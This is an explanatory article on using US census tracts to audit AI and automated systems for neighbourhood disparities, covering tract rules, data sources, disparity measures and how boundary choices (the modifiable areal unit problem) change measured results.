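# Census tracts in audits of AI systems: how boundaries and averages distort measured disparities between neighbourhoods

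## What census tracts are and how AI systems are audited with them

A census tract is a small area of the United States, usually home to a few thousand people, for which the US Census Bureau publishes statistics on race, income, housing and other topics. Tracts are drawn for statistical purposes and have no government or legal powers. Researchers and journalists use tract statistics to check whether AI systems and other automated tools treat some people worse than others. Software that prices car insurance, values homes or chooses which streets get same-day delivery produces results tied to an address. These results seldom include anyone's race or income, but an auditor who has only the address can look up the statistics for the people living in its tract.

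Studies of this kind, called disparity audits, test whether a system's outcomes differ between groups of people or between places. Their results can depend on how the map is divided into areas, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP).

The idea of census tracts dates from 1905, when Walter Laidlaw proposed permanent small areas for tracking change in New York City's neighbourhoods from one census to the next, according to the Census Bureau's history in the Federal Register (2018). Eight cities drew tracts for the 1910 census, but it took until 2000 for every county to have them.

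### From block to county

The smallest area is the block. Its edges follow streets, streams and railway lines, or invisible lines such as city limits. In a city it is often literally a block, but the Census Bureau's *Geography Program Glossary* notes that one block in remote country may cover hundreds of square miles. Neighbouring blocks form a block group, generally of 600 to 3,000 people. One or more block groups form a tract, normally of 1,200 to 8,000 people, and tracts fill a county without crossing its boundary. The Census Bureau counted these areas in the fifty states and the District of Columbia for the 2020 census:

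| Area | Number in 2020 | Average contents |
|---|---|---|
| County or equivalent | 3,143 | 27 tracts |
| Census tract | 84,414 | 3 block groups |
| Block group | 239,780 | 34 blocks |
| Block | 8,132,968 | – |

Every census block has a 15-digit code that also identifies the larger areas containing it. The Atlanta Regional Commission's *Behind the Block* explains the parts of the code: two digits for the state (13 is Georgia), three for the county (121 is Fulton), six for the tract and four for the block. The first of those four digits also gives the block group, and the first 11 digits of the full code identify the tract.

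ZIP Codes describe postal delivery routes, so the Census Bureau approximates them with ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs). It builds ZCTAs from whole blocks, and they do not nest with tracts. England's nearest counterpart to the tract is the Lower layer Super Output Area. The Office for National Statistics counts 33,755 of these areas, each with 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

### The census and the American Community Survey

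Two easily confused programmes supply data for these areas. The decennial census counts everyone in the country as of 1 April every ten years. It records a few basic characteristics, including race, and provides figures for areas as small as a single block.

The American Community Survey (ACS), a year-round sample survey, supplies most of the data an auditor wants beyond race, including income, poverty, education, commuting and home values. The Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2020) puts the sample at about 3.5 million addresses a year. That is too few to describe a tract from one year of answers, so the Bureau publishes standard one-year figures only for areas of at least 65,000 people. For smaller areas it pools five years of answers, a period in which it samples roughly one household in nine. A tract's "2020" median income in a five-year file is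 therefore an estimate for 2016 to 2020, published with a margin of error.

The Bureau designed the ACS to describe the population's characteristics and advises against using it for head counts. The Census Bureau's *Which Data Set Is Right for Me?* explains that the two also define residents differently: the ACS includes anyone currently staying at an address for more than two months, while the census places people where they live most of the time. A resort town with many winter visitors can therefore look different in the ACS and the census.

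### An audit in five steps

Most neighbourhood audits follow the same sequence. *Predicting the Past* (2025) is a good example because it documents each stage, although its model, which estimates historical property appraisals in Cincinnati, is a research tool and not a deployed product.

1. **Collect the system's outputs with their locations.** The researchers had a predicted and an actual value for each property in their test set.
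2. **Assign each output to an area.** They overlaid the outlines of the properties on a map of tract boundaries. The test properties fell in 160 tracts.
3. **Attach the area's demographics.** From the 2020 five-year ACS file they took each tract's median income, poverty, racial composition, owner occupancy and single-family housing. Median income ran from 11,831 to 161,964 dollars.
4. **Compare areas.** They plotted the model's error against these variables and calculated the correlation between each variable and the size of the error in percentage terms.
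5. **Draw a conclusion about people.** Here the paper is careful. Its stated aim was to learn whether the model performs comparably across communities, which is a narrower matter than whether it performs comparably for Black and white owners.

Each step involves a choice that can distort the result. In this case the appraisals are historical but the demographic data are from 2016 to 2020, so the data may be a poor guide to who lived around the properties when they were appraised.

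### Why auditors use tracts

Auditors use census tracts mainly because they lack data on individuals. A delivery company, for example, knows where its customers live but usually has no record of their race. Where such records exist, auditors can do without area data. In the best-known case, they did not have to infer patients' race from their neighbourhoods to study a commercial algorithm that American health providers used to enrol patients in care-management programmes. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) summarises the finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that the algorithm predicted cost instead of health, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

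Records on individuals also let auditors choose their own groupings. The 2026 paper re-examined 48,784 patient-years of synthetic data that the original team had generated from the patient records. When converted into a predicted number of illnesses, the commercial score was close to correct on average (1.35 predicted, 1.36 observed) but wrong in all five subgroups that the paper's method picked out. An auditor working from tract averages is far less able to search for subgroups where a score is wrong.

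Tract data are also free and use the same definitions across the whole country, so an auditor can compare Cincinnati with Phoenix without negotiating for access to records. According to *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026), the Urban Institute used tracts in 2020 to compare how accurately automated models value homes in majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods.

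The supply of tract data is less secure than it was. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau's parent department, restricted the methods that the Bureau may use to protect respondents' privacy. The Bureau can now only publish coarser figures or none, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a critical briefing from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU). The association expects data on neighbourhoods and rural communities to lose detail, and it reported in August that the one-year ACS figures were delayed indefinitely. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working toward a January 2027 release of the five-year file for 2021 to 2025, the one that covers tracts. The previous edition was scheduled for 29 January 2026, according to the Bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule*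 (2025).

### Measuring a disparity

Five measures recur in this literature. To see how each works, suppose a system approves or refuses applications from two tracts for a service.

| | Tract A | Tract B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Black residents | 1,000 (25%) | 3,000 (75%) |
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |

Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two approval rates. The **difference in rates** is

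$$p_B - p_A = 0.60 - 0.80 = -0.20,$$

or 20 percentage points to tract B's disadvantage. It has a direct reading: out of every hundred applicants, twenty fewer get the service.

The **ratio** divides one rate by the other:

$$\frac{p_B}{p_A} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75.$$

In employment audits, a ratio below 0.80 is the usual warning sign. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency in Barcelona, shows how much the ratio depends on the hiring stage at which the auditor measures it. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which is no significant disparity, but the ratio at the shortlisting stage was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time ones. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. In the invented tracts, an approval rate that is a quarter lower corresponds to a refusal rate that is twice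 as high (0.40/0.20 = 2.0).

The **odds ratio** avoids that. The odds of approval are the approvals divided by the refusals, and

$$\frac{p_B/(1-p_B)}{p_A/(1-p_A)} = \frac{0.60/0.40}{0.80/0.20} = \frac{1.5}{4} = 0.375.$$

The odds ratio for refusals is the reciprocal, 2.67. Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. They are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Applicants in tract B were 75% as likely to succeed, not 37.5%, even though the odds ratio is 0.375.

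With hundreds of tracts, an auditor usually fits a line through all of them. Let $x_i$ be the group's share of residents in tract $i$ and $y_i$ the outcome rate there. The **regression slope on group share** is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where the bars mark averages over tracts. With only two tracts it reduces to the change in outcome over the change in share:

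$$b = \frac{0.60-0.80}{0.75-0.25} = -0.40.$$

On this line, a tract with a Black share ten percentage points higher has an approval rate four points lower. The Cincinnati researchers calculated a correlation, which is related to the slope but measures how closely the tracts follow a line, regardless of how steep it is.

The **dissimilarity index** describes the neighbourhoods themselves and involves no output of the system. It measures how separately two groups live. If $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the numbers of each group in tract $i$, and $G$ and $H$ their totals, then

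$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\frac{g_i}{G}-\frac{h_i}{H}\right|.$$

Tract A holds 1,000 of the 4,000 Black residents and 3,000 of the 4,000 others, and tract B the reverse, so

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.25-0.75| + |0.75-0.25|\right) = 0.50.$$

Half of one group would have to move for the two tracts to have the same mix. The index indicates how much an auditor can learn about race from a tract. If $D = 1$, the two groups share no tract, so an auditor can tell a person's group from their address. Comparing tracts can't show anything about race if $D = 0$, because every tract then has the same mix.

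### Unfair to places or unfair to people

Applicants from tract B are approved less often. The system could be disadvantaging people for living in tract B or for being Black, and the approval rates above are consistent with either explanation. Auditors often treat the two as one question.

Assume that applicants have the same racial mix as residents. Suppose first that the system uses only the address and approves 80% of applicants in tract A and 60% in tract B. Black applicants then receive 200 approvals in A and 450 in B, or 65% overall, against 75% for everyone else. This 10-point gap arises only because Black applicants are more likely than others to live in B. A white applicant in B is less likely to be approved than a Black applicant in A.

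Now suppose the system ignores the address and approves 50% of Black applicants and 90% of others wherever they live. Tract A gets 125 + 675 = 800 approvals and tract B gets 375 + 225 = 600, as before, but the gap between the groups is now 40 points. Removing the address from the system's inputs would eliminate the unfairness in the address-only case but would have no effect here.

Some audits rely on assumptions to estimate a model's accuracy for a typical member of each racial group from the make-up of areas. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) tested a model that predicts where people will go next in this way. With ZIP Code Tabulation Areas, the score was 0.390 for white users and 0.335 for Black users. With counties, it was 0.383 and 0.351, a gap little more than half as wide. If such an estimate assigns each resident the area's average, it can measure only differences between areas, not differences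 between neighbours within an area.

How well a disparity between neighbourhoods supports a conclusion about people depends on how the system makes its decisions. *Position* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) collects several cases that look similar but differ in this respect. A Bloomberg investigation found in 2016 that Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately left out minority neighbourhoods, in a pattern that income alone could not explain. Everyone at an excluded address goes without the service, so little inference is needed to get from places to people. ProPublica compared car insurance premiums for drivers of equal risk and found higher prices in minority neighbourhoods. That is strong evidence about neighbourhoods, but white drivers who live in them pay the higher prices too. Studies of ride-hailing in Chicago found higher prices for trips to or from areas with more nonwhite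 or poor residents. The passenger may live at neither end of the trip, so this case supports the weakest conclusion about people of the three.

This distinction matters in American law because federal rules on housing, credit and employment protect people by characteristics such as race and national origin, not by address. Saxena and colleagues describe two routes to a claim. Disparate treatment concerns intent, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule produces worse outcomes for a protected group. The address-only system above could fall under disparate impact if someone can show the 10-point gap between groups, not just the 20-point gap between tracts.

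Saxena and colleagues argue that a ZIP code can count as an immutable characteristic for families who have no real means of moving, and so deserves legal protection. Illinois legislators have tried something similar for car insurance. One bill to ban the use of ZIP codes in insurance quotes failed, and another followed in February 2023. Under a rule like that, an auditor would only need to show a disparity between places. Without one, the auditor still has to establish which residents of tract B the system turned down.

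## How population thresholds and boundary rules shape tracts

Walter Laidlaw wanted areas that would stay the same from one census to the next, and the rules for drawing tracts still serve that aim. Local enthusiasts did much of the early work. Ten more cities drew tracts just before the 1930 census, largely thanks to Howard Whipple Green, a Cleveland statistician who urged citizens to set up tract committees for over twenty-five years. The Census Bureau issued its first criteria in 1934 and made tract figures a standard part of its publications with the 1940 census.

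The latest criteria are those for the 2020 census, which the Bureau published in the Federal Register in 2018. They differ little from the 2010 ones. These are the limits for an ordinary tract:

| | Minimum | Optimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Housing units | 480 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

The second row is the first divided by 2.5, the average number of people in an American household.

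### What the size limits do

The minimum exists because a sample survey such as the ACS needs enough households in each tract to produce usable estimates, and because figures for a handful of people could expose someone's private details. The maximum keeps tracts small and roughly comparable across the country.

A tract needs to meet only one of the two minimums. The Bureau added the housing limits for 2010 to account for seasonal communities, such as ski and beach resorts, which can be nearly empty on census day, 1 April. A resort with 500 homes qualifies as a tract even if only 100 people live there that day. If an auditor divides a year's events by those 100 people, the rate will be far too high.

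The population limits also have exceptions. A county with fewer than 1,200 people becomes a single tract. Local reviewers may leave a tract above 8,000 people if they care more about comparing it with its past data, or below 1,200 if they expect it to grow.

Because the rules are meant to give tracts similar populations, tracts vary widely in land area. A tract of 4,000 people covers a fifth of a square mile at a density of 20,000 people per square mile, but 400 square miles at a density of 10. Suppose a delivery service reaches every home within a mile of its depot, an area of about 3.1 square miles. In the city, that area is the size of about 16 tracts, so an auditor can say with some confidence which tracts have the service. In the country, it is less than 1% of one tract, so marking the tract as either served or unserved will be wrong for some of its residents.

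### Counting tracts or counting people

In an unweighted comparison, a tract of 1,200 people counts as much as a tract of 8,000, so each resident of the smaller tract has 6.7 times as much influence on the result as each resident of the larger one.

This can create a disparity by itself. Suppose an auditor compares four majority-white tracts, all with an approval rate of 70%, with four majority-Black tracts. One of the majority-Black tracts has 8,000 residents and an approval rate of 80%. The other three have 1,200 residents each and a rate of 50%. Write $y_i$ for the rate in tract $i$, $n_i$ for its population and $k$ for the number of tracts. The unweighted average for the majority-Black tracts is

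$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i y_i = \frac{0.80 + 3(0.50)}{4} = 0.575,$$

which is 12.5 points below the white tracts. Weighting by population gives

$$\bar{y}_w = \frac{\sum_i n_i y_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{8{,}000(0.80) + 3{,}600(0.50)}{11{,}600} = 0.707,$$

and the gap is gone. The two averages always differ by

$$\bar{y}_w - \bar{y} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n, y)}{\bar{n}},$$

where the numerator is the covariance between population and outcome across the tracts and $\bar{n}$ is the average population. Weighting makes no difference if outcomes are unrelated to tract size. That is a risky thing to assume, because tracts near the maximum are often places where developers have been building and tracts near the minimum are often places that people have been leaving. A system that values homes or prices insurance may well treat the two differently for reasons connected with growth.

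The right average depends on the question. An auditor asking whether a company leaves out neighbourhoods can reasonably count each neighbourhood once. An auditor asking about people should weight each neighbourhood by the number of people the system affected. Applicant counts are better weights than resident counts, if the auditor has them. A regression can use the same weights $w_i$ by choosing the line that minimises $\sum_i w_i (y_i - a - b x_i)^2$.

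### Where the lines may run

County boundaries override every other rule for ordinary tracts, so a county contains only whole tracts. This suits an audit of a county assessor's valuation model.

In nine north-eastern states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, the Census Bureau accepts any city or town limit as a tract boundary because these limits rarely move. In almost every other state it accepts a city limit only where two cities share it, so a tract in Georgia or Texas can lie partly inside a city and partly outside. If half of a tract's 4,000 residents live outside the city, and the city's police, guided by a prediction system, make 200 stops in the part they patrol, dividing by the whole tract's population gives 50 stops per 1,000 residents. Dividing by the population inside the city gives 100 per 1,000.

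A tract must also be reasonably compact and in one piece, so that its figures describe a single place. The main exception is for land with too few people to form its own tract. An island with 300 residents, for example, joins the nearest suitable tract on the mainland. If a delivery company serves the mainland but skips the island, the tract's average will barely reflect the island's lack of service.

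Within a county, tract boundaries should follow visible features, such as roads, rivers, railway tracks and high-tension power lines. These features seldom move, and fieldworkers can find them on the ground and in aerial images. Reviewers who move a boundary should not shift it from a major feature, such as a highway, to a minor one, such as a neighbourhood road.

A tract boundary that follows a railway can work well for an audit if the railway separates two communities, because the tracts on either side then have distinct populations. But a busy road can also be the middle of a neighbourhood. Suppose 4,000 people, 90% of them Black, live around a main street, half on each side, and beyond them on each side live 2,000 people who are 10% Black. A boundary down the main street produces two tracts of 4,000, each 50% Black. The dissimilarity index between them is zero, and comparing them cannot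 show anything about race.

Records of police stops, crashes and camera readings often give a junction as the location, and a junction may lie exactly on a tract boundary. An error of a few metres, or a software default, then determines which neighbourhood the event is counted in.

### Prisons, campuses and near-empty tracts

The census counts prisoners at the prison and students at the college where they live. Local reviewers can make such places special use tracts, a category that also covers parks, airports, large lakes and business districts. Each special use tract must have either almost no residents or enough to meet the ordinary limits. So a prison with 2,000 inmates can have its own tract, while one with 700 has to share one with its neighbours.

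A prison or campus distorts the figures for the people who share its tract. Suppose a town of 2,400 people, 5% of them Black, is in the same tract as a prison with 1,600 inmates, 60% of them Black. The tract is recorded as 27% Black. The inmates aren't insuring cars or selling houses, so an audit of either market would attribute the experience of a 5% Black town to a 27% Black neighbourhood. Median household income doesn't count inmates, so the prison changes the tract's racial make-up but not its income figure. Students who rent near a campus do form households, and they can make a prosperous college town look poor.

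Such cases are not rare. In one county commission district in Lake County, Tennessee, 86% of the census population is in a correctional facility, according to the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns to have inmates counted at their home addresses. Census figures for prisons also contain errors. Kajstura (2026), writing for the same group, reports that the 2020 census put at least one prison or jail in the wrong place in every state, and that a mistake involving Angola Prison in Louisiana changed the recorded race of thousands of people. The Bureau publishes the number of people in such institutions alongside its redistricting data, so an auditor can at least flag the tracts where they make up a large share of the population.

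Tracts with very few residents can also distort averages. Suppose nine tracts each have 4,000 residents and 200 police stops, and a tenth, around an airport, has 20 residents and 60 stops. The ordinary tracts have 50 stops per 1,000 residents and the airport tract has 3,000, although most of the people stopped there presumably live elsewhere. Including the airport tract raises the unweighted average from 50 to 345, but raises the population-weighted average only to 52.

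Rates based on few cases also swing widely by chance. If each applicant has a probability $p$ of approval, the standard error of the approval rate among $m$ applicants is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points for 400 applicants and 23 points for four. A ranking of the best- and worst-treated tracts will therefore tend to have tiny tracts at both ends. Auditors can exclude tracts below a certain size, but they should fix the cut-off before they see the results.

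Business districts may create more such tracts. During the 2018 consultation, eleven commenters asked the Bureau to accept 1,200 jobs in place of 1,200 residents, mainly to help transport planners. The Bureau instead dropped its minimum land area for special use tracts and suggested that those drawn around workplaces have at least 1,200 jobs. In such a tract, a ride-hailing or policing system deals mostly with people whom the residential statistics do not describe.

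### Who draws the lines

The Census Bureau shares the work with local bodies through a process described in its *2020 Census Participant Statistical Areas Program (PSAP) Information Guide* (2018). The Bureau invited regional planning agencies and tribal, state, county and local governments to take part, and gave them a proposed map. From January 2019 they had 120 days to accept it, change it or start again from the 2010 tracts, using software that checked their changes against the criteria. A year later they had 90 days to verify the result. The Bureau could alter or reject anything that broke the rules.

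Planners in neighbouring regions may draw tracts differently because they have different priorities. For example, one agency may split a tract of 8,500 people while another keeps it whole.

The Census Bureau asks reviewers to split a tract or merge it with a neighbour rather than redraw its outer boundary. Data users can then add the pieces of a split tract together and compare the total with earlier figures. For merged tracts, the Bureau recommends keeping the old boundary as a line between block groups, so that the former tracts remain visible. It encourages redrawing only to avoid dividing an American Indian reservation among more tracts than necessary.

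This preference for stability leaves some tract estimates unreliable. In 2018 a team of researchers proposed that the Bureau combine any tract whose estimates were too imprecise with an adjacent one before releasing the data. The Bureau called the idea intriguing but said it did not have time to study it before the 2020 review began. It was particularly concerned that tracts might have to be combined differently for different variables. A tract could then be paired with its northern neighbour for income and its southern neighbour for race, so an auditor could not relate income to race for the same area. Overlapping combinations might also let someone subtract one published figure from another and recover the small numbers that the Bureau meant to protect. The Bureau left the tracts separate, so the data auditors receive still include the imprecise estimates.

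### When tracts change

The number of tracts rose from 73,057 in 2010 to 84,414 in 2020. When reviewers split a tract, each part gets a new suffix, so tract 205 becomes 205.01 and 205.02. The old code disappears from the new files. An auditor who matches a system's 2010 tract codes to 2020 data and drops unmatched rows will lose many of the places that grew fastest.

The usual remedy is a crosswalk, a table of weights for converting figures from one set of areas to another. If $w_{ij}$ is the share of old tract $i$'s residents who live in new tract $j$, the estimated count for the new tract is

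$$\hat{x}_j = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i.$$

When tracts merge, every weight is 1 and the counts are exact, although medians still cannot be added. When a tract splits, the formula assumes that every group is spread across the old tract in the same proportions. Suppose a tract of 9,000 people, 3,000 of them Black, splits into parts of 5,000 and 4,000. The crosswalk assigns 1,667 Black residents to the first part and 1,333 to the second, so both appear to be one-third Black. If 2,700 live in the first part and 300 in the second, the true shares are 54% and 7.5%, and the conversion has erased the difference an audit is meant to measure. Census block counts can reduce this error for race, but the ACS publishes no block data, so the problem remains for income.

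In 2022 the Census Bureau replaced Connecticut's eight counties with nine planning regions as the state's county equivalents. The tract boundaries stayed the same, but the county digits in the tract codes changed. Joining 2020 codes to a newer ACS file without translating them can drop the entire state.

### Preparing for 2030

The next review of tracts should run from 2028 to 2030, according to slides for Massachusetts legislators, *2025 06 16 MA Senate Informational Briefing* (2025). CTAS's *2030 Census Geography Update Programs Come into Focus* reports that the Census Bureau plans to reuse the six programmes through which it consulted local governments on addresses and boundaries for 2020. Last time, the Bureau published the final tract criteria about two months before local reviewers started work. If it followed a similar timetable, the 2018 criteria would stay in force for another year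 or more.

In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed new rules on who counts as a resident and what the census may ask. The census would cover only citizens and lawful permanent residents and would no longer ask about race or ethnicity, according to the National Association of Counties' *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026). The association notes that writing the residence rules into federal regulations would make them harder to change later.

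The proposal would change tract populations without moving any boundaries. The Minnesota State Demographic Center's *Census 2030* (2026) lists international students, refugees and holders of work visas among those left out, so counts in tracts around universities could fall sharply. It also warns that the Bureau would judge residence based on the period from 3 January to 1 April, so people who winter in the South could be counted there instead of in their Minnesota tracts. The Bureau would still count prisoners at the prison.

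For audits of racial disparity, losing the race question would matter most. The ACS is a separate survey, but statisticians use census counts to weight surveys. The Minnesota demographers expect reliable race data to become harder to produce. The public had until 13 October to comment, according to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026). By Kajstura's count, more than 112,000 comments opposed the plan.

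### England's alternative

The 2020 criteria do not require the residents of a tract to resemble one another. The Census Bureau used to describe tracts as relatively homogeneous when first drawn, but the boundaries mostly stay in place as neighbourhoods change.

England made similarity an explicit goal. The Office for National Statistics built its smallest census areas, called output areas, once it had the answers to the 2001 census, whereas American reviewers draw tracts before the count. The office first grouped adjacent postcodes, then moved postcodes between groups and kept the moves that improved the overall result. It aimed for compact areas of similar population size, with similar housing within each area, judged by dwelling type and whether residents owned or rented. Each area needed at least 40 households and 100 people. The office then combined output areas into Lower layer Super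 Output Areas, again favouring social similarity. Later censuses kept most of the boundaries, so these areas can also become more mixed over time.

This difference affects comparisons between the two countries. If the housing around the main street in the earlier example differs from the housing on either side, a method that rewards similarity would tend to keep the 4,000 people in the middle together, with a separate area of 2,000 on each side. The dissimilarity index would then be 0.80, compared with zero when the boundary ran down the main street. All of these areas would satisfy the American population limits. If a pricing system shows a wider gap between neighbourhoods in Leeds than in Cleveland, part of the reason may be that the English areas were designed to differ from one another.

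## How the size and placement of boundaries change a measured disparity

Redrawing the boundaries around the main street raised the dissimilarity index from zero to 0.80, although nobody had moved. This is an example of the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP). The areas are "modifiable" because their boundaries could have been drawn differently. According to *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004), Gehlke and Biehl described part of the problem in 1934, and the geographers Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979.

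The modifiable areal unit problem has two parts. The scale effect is the change in a result when an analyst uses larger or smaller areas, for example tracts instead of block groups. The zoning effect is the change when the boundaries move but the number of areas stays about the same. The main street example was roughly a zoning effect. In practice the two are hard to separate, because merging areas also changes where the remaining boundaries run.

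Even a simple average can change with the choice of areas. Wong calculated the average non-white share of areas in Washington, D.C., from the 2000 census. It was 71.8% across 433 block groups, 72.4% across 188 tracts and 56.1% across 27 ZIP code areas, while the share for the whole city was 69.2%. Weighting by population would bring all three averages back to about 69%, but correlations and regression slopes have no equally simple correction.

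### Eight blocks in a ring

Suppose a fraud-detection system flags people for investigation, and an auditor asks whether it flags more people in places with more minority residents. The audit covers eight blocks of 100 people each, arranged in a ring so that block 8 is next to block 1.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
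| Flag rate | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Across the eight blocks, the correlation between minority share and flag rate is zero. The blocks that are 90% minority have the same flag rate as the blocks that are 10% minority, and the blocks with unusually high or low flag rates are all 50% minority. If each block's rate applies to all its residents, the system flags 80 of the 400 minority residents and 80 of the 400 others, which is 20% of each group.

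Now suppose the auditor can get data only for pairs of neighbouring blocks. There are two ways to pair neighbours around the ring:

| Map A | Minority share | Flag rate | Map B | Minority share | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1–2 | 70% | 25% | Blocks 2–3 | 30% | 25% |
| Blocks 3–4 | 30% | 15% | Blocks 4–5 | 70% | 15% |
| Blocks 5–6 | 70% | 25% | Blocks 6–7 | 30% | 25% |
| Blocks 7–8 | 30% | 15% | Blocks 8–1 | 70% | 15% |

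The correlation between minority share and flag rate is +1 on map A and −1 on map B. For every ten-point increase in minority share, the flag rate rises by 2.5 percentage points on map A and falls by 2.5 on map B. An auditor who gave every resident the average rate of their area would estimate that the system flags 22% of minority residents and 18% of others on map A, but 18% of minority residents and 22% of others on map B. Weighting by population would not change these results, because every area has 200 residents.

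Using larger areas doesn't solve the problem. Any four consecutive blocks have a minority share of 50% and a flag rate of 20%, so if the auditor cuts the ring into halves, both halves have the same values and the auditor can't calculate a correlation.

In these contrived numbers, flag rates peak one block clockwise from each of the two heavily minority blocks. Map A groups each peak block with the heavily minority block on one side of it, and map B groups it with the 10% minority block on the other side. A system that reacted to something on the edge of a neighbourhood, such as a shopping street with many disputed card payments, could produce a pattern like this.

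### What averaging discards

Correlations and regression slopes both start from the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same places. Let $x_i$ be the minority share of block $i$ and $y_i$ its flag rate. Group the $N$ blocks into areas, and let $n_a$ be the number of blocks in area $a$, with averages $\bar{x}_a$ and $\bar{y}_a$. If the blocks have equal populations, then

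$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_a\sum_{i\in a}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a(\bar{x}_a-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_a-\bar{y})}_{\text{between areas}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_a\sum_{i\in a}(x_i-\bar{x}_a)(y_i-\bar{y}_a)}_{\text{within areas}}.$$

Each block's difference from the overall average equals its difference from its area's average plus that area's difference from the overall average. When these differences are squared and summed over all blocks, the cross terms vanish because the differences within each area add up to zero.

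The total depends only on the blocks. The boundaries determine how it divides into the two parts, and anyone working from area averages sees only the part between areas. In the ring, measured in squared percentage points, the split is:

| | Total | Between areas | Within areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | +100 | −100 |
| Map B | 0 | −100 | +100 |

On map A, blocks 1 and 2 are averaged as a pair. Block 1's minority share is 20 points above the pair's average, and its flag rate is 5 points below. Block 2 differs from the averages by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so the block with the higher minority share has the lower flag rate. Averaging the two blocks removes this negative relationship and leaves only the positive relationship between pairs.

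Averaging leaves the covariance unchanged if every area is uniform in either minority share or flag rate, because the within-area part is then zero. If the blocks within each area all have the same minority share, the regression slope of flag rate on minority share is also the same for areas as for blocks. The correlation would still rise, because averaging removes some of the variation in flag rates, which is one reason to report the slope as well as the correlation. But American tracts need not be uniform, and an auditor with only tract averages can't check whether they are.

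### Why larger areas tend to give stronger correlations

Working with census tracts, Gehlke and Biehl found that the correlation coefficient tended to increase with the size of the areas. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) showed the same tendency in the 1930 census. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the share of residents who were Black and the share who were illiterate was 0.773. Grouping the states into the Census Bureau's nine divisions raised it to 0.946. The negative correlation between the share born abroad and the share who were illiterate also strengthened, from −0.526 to −0.619.

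Robinson's explanation was a formula that he derived for people within areas. It works equally well for blocks:

$$r_B = \frac{r - r_W\sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}}{\eta_x\,\eta_y}.$$

Here $r_B$ is the correlation between area averages, $r$ the correlation across all blocks and $r_W$ the correlation within areas. The terms $\eta_x^2$ and $\eta_y^2$ are the fractions of the variation in $x$ and $y$ that lie between areas. In the ring, half of the variation in each variable lies between pairs, and $r$ is zero. On map A, $r_W$ is −1, so $r_B$ = 0.5/0.5 = +1.

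Merging areas has two opposing effects on the area correlation. The areas become more mixed, so more of the relationship lies inside them, which raises $r_W$ and lowers the area correlation. But less of the variation lies between areas, so $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$ shrink, and because they are in the denominator, the area correlation rises. Robinson found that the second effect is usually stronger. For example, suppose the correlation is 0.30 across blocks and 0.20 within areas, and half of the variation lies between areas. The area correlation is then 0.40. If the auditor merges those areas until only a quarter of the variation lies between them and $r_W$ has risen to 0.25, the area correlation rises to 0.45.

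In Wong's figures for Washington, moving from block groups to the larger census tracts had a mild effect. The standard deviation of the non-white share fell from 0.344 to 0.327, and the correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents rose from 0.280 to 0.325.

The loss can be much greater over larger areas. *Problems of Scale and Zoning* (Mennis, 2019) maps the Hispanic population of Philadelphia and four neighbouring counties. No county is more than 12% Hispanic, but the tract map shows clear concentrations in north-east Philadelphia and the south of Chester County. An audit by county would average these neighbourhoods with places where hardly any Hispanic people live.

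A stronger correlation is weak evidence of a stronger disparity if the areas are large. The same system, behaving in the same way, may show a correlation of 0.7 across counties and 0.4 across tracts.

### Segregation and inequality measures can only fall

A disparity involves two quantities, minority share and outcome, and can grow, shrink or change sign as areas merge. Measures of how unevenly a single quantity is spread are more predictable. Gupta, Long and colleagues (2021) proved in *Spatial Dimensions of Algorithmic Transparency* that many of them, including the dissimilarity index and the Gini index of income inequality, fall steadily as nested areas get larger.

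For the dissimilarity index, the reason takes one line. In the formula for the index, let $d_i = g_i/G - h_i/H$ be the gap between area $i$'s shares of the two groups. If areas 1 and 2 merge, their contribution goes from $|d_1| + |d_2|$ to $|d_1 + d_2|$, and

$$|d_1 + d_2| \le |d_1| + |d_2|.$$

Merging two areas never raises the index, and lowers it only if one area has more than its share of the first group and the other has less. The index for tracts is therefore never higher than the index for the block groups inside them. In the ring, the index is 0.40 for single blocks, 0.40 on both maps of pairs, and zero for half-rings. The Gini index behaves similarly, because replacing the incomes in two places with their average is like moving money from the richer place to the poorer one, which lowers the index.

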